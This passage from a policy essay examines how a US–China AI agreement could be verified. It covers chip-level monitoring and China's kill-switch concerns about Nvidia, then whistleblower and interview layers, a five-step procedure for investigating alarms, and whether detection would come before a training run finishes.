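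States may accept more intrusion after a shock. Baker and colleagues point to the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001, which led to fairly quick cooperation, even between rivals. An AI-enabled terrorist attack or a near miss might do the same, and governments would then have to use whatever technology was ready. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* observed in 2023 that states would probably tolerate a smaller burden from AI verification than from nuclear verification because AI security was a lower priority, but that this priority could change.

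Baker and colleagues argue that if an exporting country could verify how its chips were used, it could rely less on export bans that cover whole countries. American firms would then sell more chips, and a buyer such as China would have a reason to accept the monitoring.

Daley also considers a less demanding agreement, in which each state would declare training runs above a certain size in advance and let the other monitor them, but neither would have to stop training. This would reduce the risk of surprise and might appeal to governments that both expect to keep developing AI.

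### Why the leader might refuse

A state that is ahead in AI may not want to give rivals even the warning that comes from declaring its runs. Daley accepts that a large enough lead might bring a lasting and decisive advantage. If it does, declaring each run would shrink that advantage by giving rivals time to react, so the leader would have no reason to join an agreement that a follower would welcome. In Coe and Vaynman's formula, a decisive advantage is a very large G, so the leader would also need near-perfect monitoring before it could trust the follower.

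President Trump has made this argument. After the September 2026 summit he put the American lead at a year or more and said, "I'm not looking to open it up," according to CBS News. A few days later he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord with the heads of six American technology companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). At the Shenzhen summit in November he said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reports. Treasury Secretary Bessent called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models and said that chip restrictions were tightening, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

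China's public position is warmer but just as vague about verification. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). None of these statements includes an offer of inspections.

The leader's argument is weaker if the lead is temporary. A government with a year's lead can't be sure of keeping it, and if it fell behind, it would want to know what its rival was training. But the follower may refuse limits while it is behind. Vaynman and Volpe observe that China seems unwilling to consider arms control until it has caught up with the United States. If both attitudes carry over to AI, agreement may be possible only when the two sides are roughly level, or when both fear the technology more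 than each other.

Neither China nor the United States has much practice with outside monitors at home, and a treaty would give foreigners a kind of access that neither government yet guarantees to its own independent experts. In The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, the analyst Poe Zhao explains that Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but no rule gives an independent evaluator continuing access while a company develops a model. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed such access in the United States, but it isn't law there either.

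### Fear of the off switch

China has already objected to possible monitoring through American chips. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over concerns that the H20, a chip sold in China, could be tracked and turned off remotely (Fortune, 2025). According to Xinhua (2025), the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips and a claim that American AI experts had revealed that the technology for tracking and remote shutdown was mature. The regulator asked Nvidia for an explanation and proof. Xinhua's account contains no evidence of a backdoor.

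In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or any remote means of control, and argued against adding them. Hospital scanners and air-traffic systems use its processors, and an attacker who found a built-in switch could disable them. Nvidia cited the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the NSA introduced in 1993 with built-in government access. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and the built-in access undermined users' confidence.

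The denial is plausible, but Nvidia cannot easily prove it, because it would have to show that a chip with billions of parts contains nothing hidden. That is as hard as showing that a country contains no hidden cluster. TRT World reports that China's regulator has also questioned whether location checks could serve as backdoors, although security specialists say that engineers can build them without weakening a chip or exposing its user's data.

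Nvidia accepts monitoring software that customers know about and agree to. A treaty could similarly let the verifier read a chip's activity without giving anyone the means to switch the chip off. This would remove the worst fear, that a rival could disable a state's chips, but the parties could respond to a violation only by political means, after it had started.

Surveillance is a separate worry, because a government that can see what every large cluster is doing has power over its own companies and critics, and an international body with the same information would have power over whole countries. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that verification could hinder innovation and concentrate information and power. They would limit verification to very large uses of compute, restrict what taps and sensors can do, and require several parties to approve any enforcement action. These safeguards work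 only if the parties keep to them, and a government could later extend monitoring to smaller clusters.

### What people know

Baker and colleagues describe six layers, three of which do not depend on chips: whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. They count these three separately because each can fail for a different reason.

| Layer | Where the evidence comes from | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
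| Whistleblowers | Someone who knows about a violation decides to report it | Few people know, and they are loyal or afraid |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare their answers | Staff lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Agents, hacking and intercepted messages | Good secrecy, or a finding that other states cannot check |

A state might frighten every potential whistleblower but still fail to prepare 200 people to tell interviewers the same story. Even if it did both, a rival might intercept a message. Whistleblowing, interviews and interception need little new technology, so states could start using them well before the chip-based layers are ready.

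The more people know about a forbidden run, the more likely it is that someone will report it. If 300 people know and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 95%. With 20 people, it is 18%. This assumes that they decide independently, which is doubtful in a state that threatens their families. A small, loyal team would make both whistleblowing and interviews less likely to reveal the run.

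Iraq shows both the value and the limits of such evidence. For years it hid most of its biological weapons programme and parts of its nuclear programme from inspectors. The inspectors learned of this hidden work only when Saddam's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel, which they could not have planned. But in 2002 American intelligence concluded that Iraq was still pursuing these weapons, almost entirely because it presumed that a state so good at concealment must be hiding something.

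Better lie detection would make interviews more useful, but Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse the technology.

### From an alarm to a finding

An alarm from a chip or power meter is a reason to ask questions, but it does not prove a breach. Nuclear inspectors treat anomalies the same way. In 1992 they found that North Korea's plutonium samples did not match its declaration. They asked for an explanation, then for access to two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and in April 1993 the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency found it in breach of its obligations.

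An AI agreement would need something similar, because most alarms would be false. The 60 power meters at the large site described earlier might alone raise 20 to 30 false alarms a year. Daley imagines a technical secretariat that both states govern. It would compare chip records with other evidence and request access to a site if something looked wrong. A full procedure might have five steps, each revealing more than the one before.

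1. **Technical query.** The secretariat tells the operator which equipment raised the alarm and when. The operator might reply that a faulty power controller was to blame, or that it had forgotten to declare a job.
2. **A re-run or another sensor.** The secured cluster repeats the declared work from those hours, or inspectors put current probes on a sample of the chips. Either would test the explanation without exposing the rest of the site.
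3. **Managed access.** Inspectors enter the part of the building in question. The operator may cover unrelated equipment, but has to settle the inspectors' doubts in some other way if it does.
4. **Interviews.** Inspectors question the people who assign work to the chips, separately and at short notice.
5. **Joint finding.** The secretariat reports that it has explained the alarm, that it could not explain it, or that a breach took place.

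The United States and China plan to set up a channel for AI incidents, which could eventually carry a first query after an alarm. The Straits Times describes it as a direct way for them to alert each other to serious incidents. But according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), they had not settled when it would start, which incidents it would cover or what information each side would share.

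The hardest case to judge is a state that refuses access. Baker and colleagues suggest either presuming that a state which will not cooperate is hiding a violation, or treating the refusal itself as a breach. The presumption would have been wrong about Iraq. Treating refusal as a procedural breach is safer, because the secretariat can penalise it without claiming to know what is in the building.

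A state that learns of a forbidden run from a spy may be unwilling to share the evidence, since doing so could expose the spy. It could instead use the tip to request a visit and let the inspectors find evidence that everyone can examine.

Daley proposes that the parties agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and on a scale of consequences, such as more inspections or loss of access to each other's markets. Daley would keep penalties light until the last step. Coe and Vaynman note that punishing states over frequent false alarms makes an agreement harder to sustain, because a state that may be punished even if it complies has less reason to do so.

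### Would the finding come before the run ends?

Daley writes that finding a run after someone has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning". By then the copy can be anywhere. When the great powers limited battleships between the world wars, they had time to respond to a violation because a ship took years to build. A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes only 29 days on 100,000 H100s and about 12 on the same number of GB300s.

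| Method | When the first evidence would appear |
|---|---|
| Current probe on one chip | A median of 3.0 seconds after training starts, in Kimpson's test |
| Power meter on a building | Within a day for 87% of the best-disguised runs, in simulation |
| Monthly compute accounting | Up to a month later |
| Random inspection of chips' stored records | Up to a month after the run ends, in Shavit's worked example |

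The inquiry could easily take longer than the detection. Suppose a power meter raises an alarm after one day. The query then takes two days, the re-run five, the site visit five, and the interviews and finding five. The secretariat would reach its conclusion on day 18, with more than a third of the H100 run still to go. The GB300 run would end during the site visit. Deadlines therefore have to suit the fastest hardware on the site and shorten when the operator installs newer chips.

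The secretariat could also ask the operator to pause the chips in question until it reached a finding. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, pausing 100,000 chips for a week would cost about $34 million, a large loss for an operator that turns out to be honest. A cheaper option is to let the work continue but block large transfers out of the building, so that no copy of the model can leave over the network.

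Small hidden clusters give other governments more time to respond. A run of 10^26 FLOP on 4,000 secret H100s would take two years. The chips would be unmonitored, but if an engineer reported the run after ten months, other governments would have more than a year to act before it finished.
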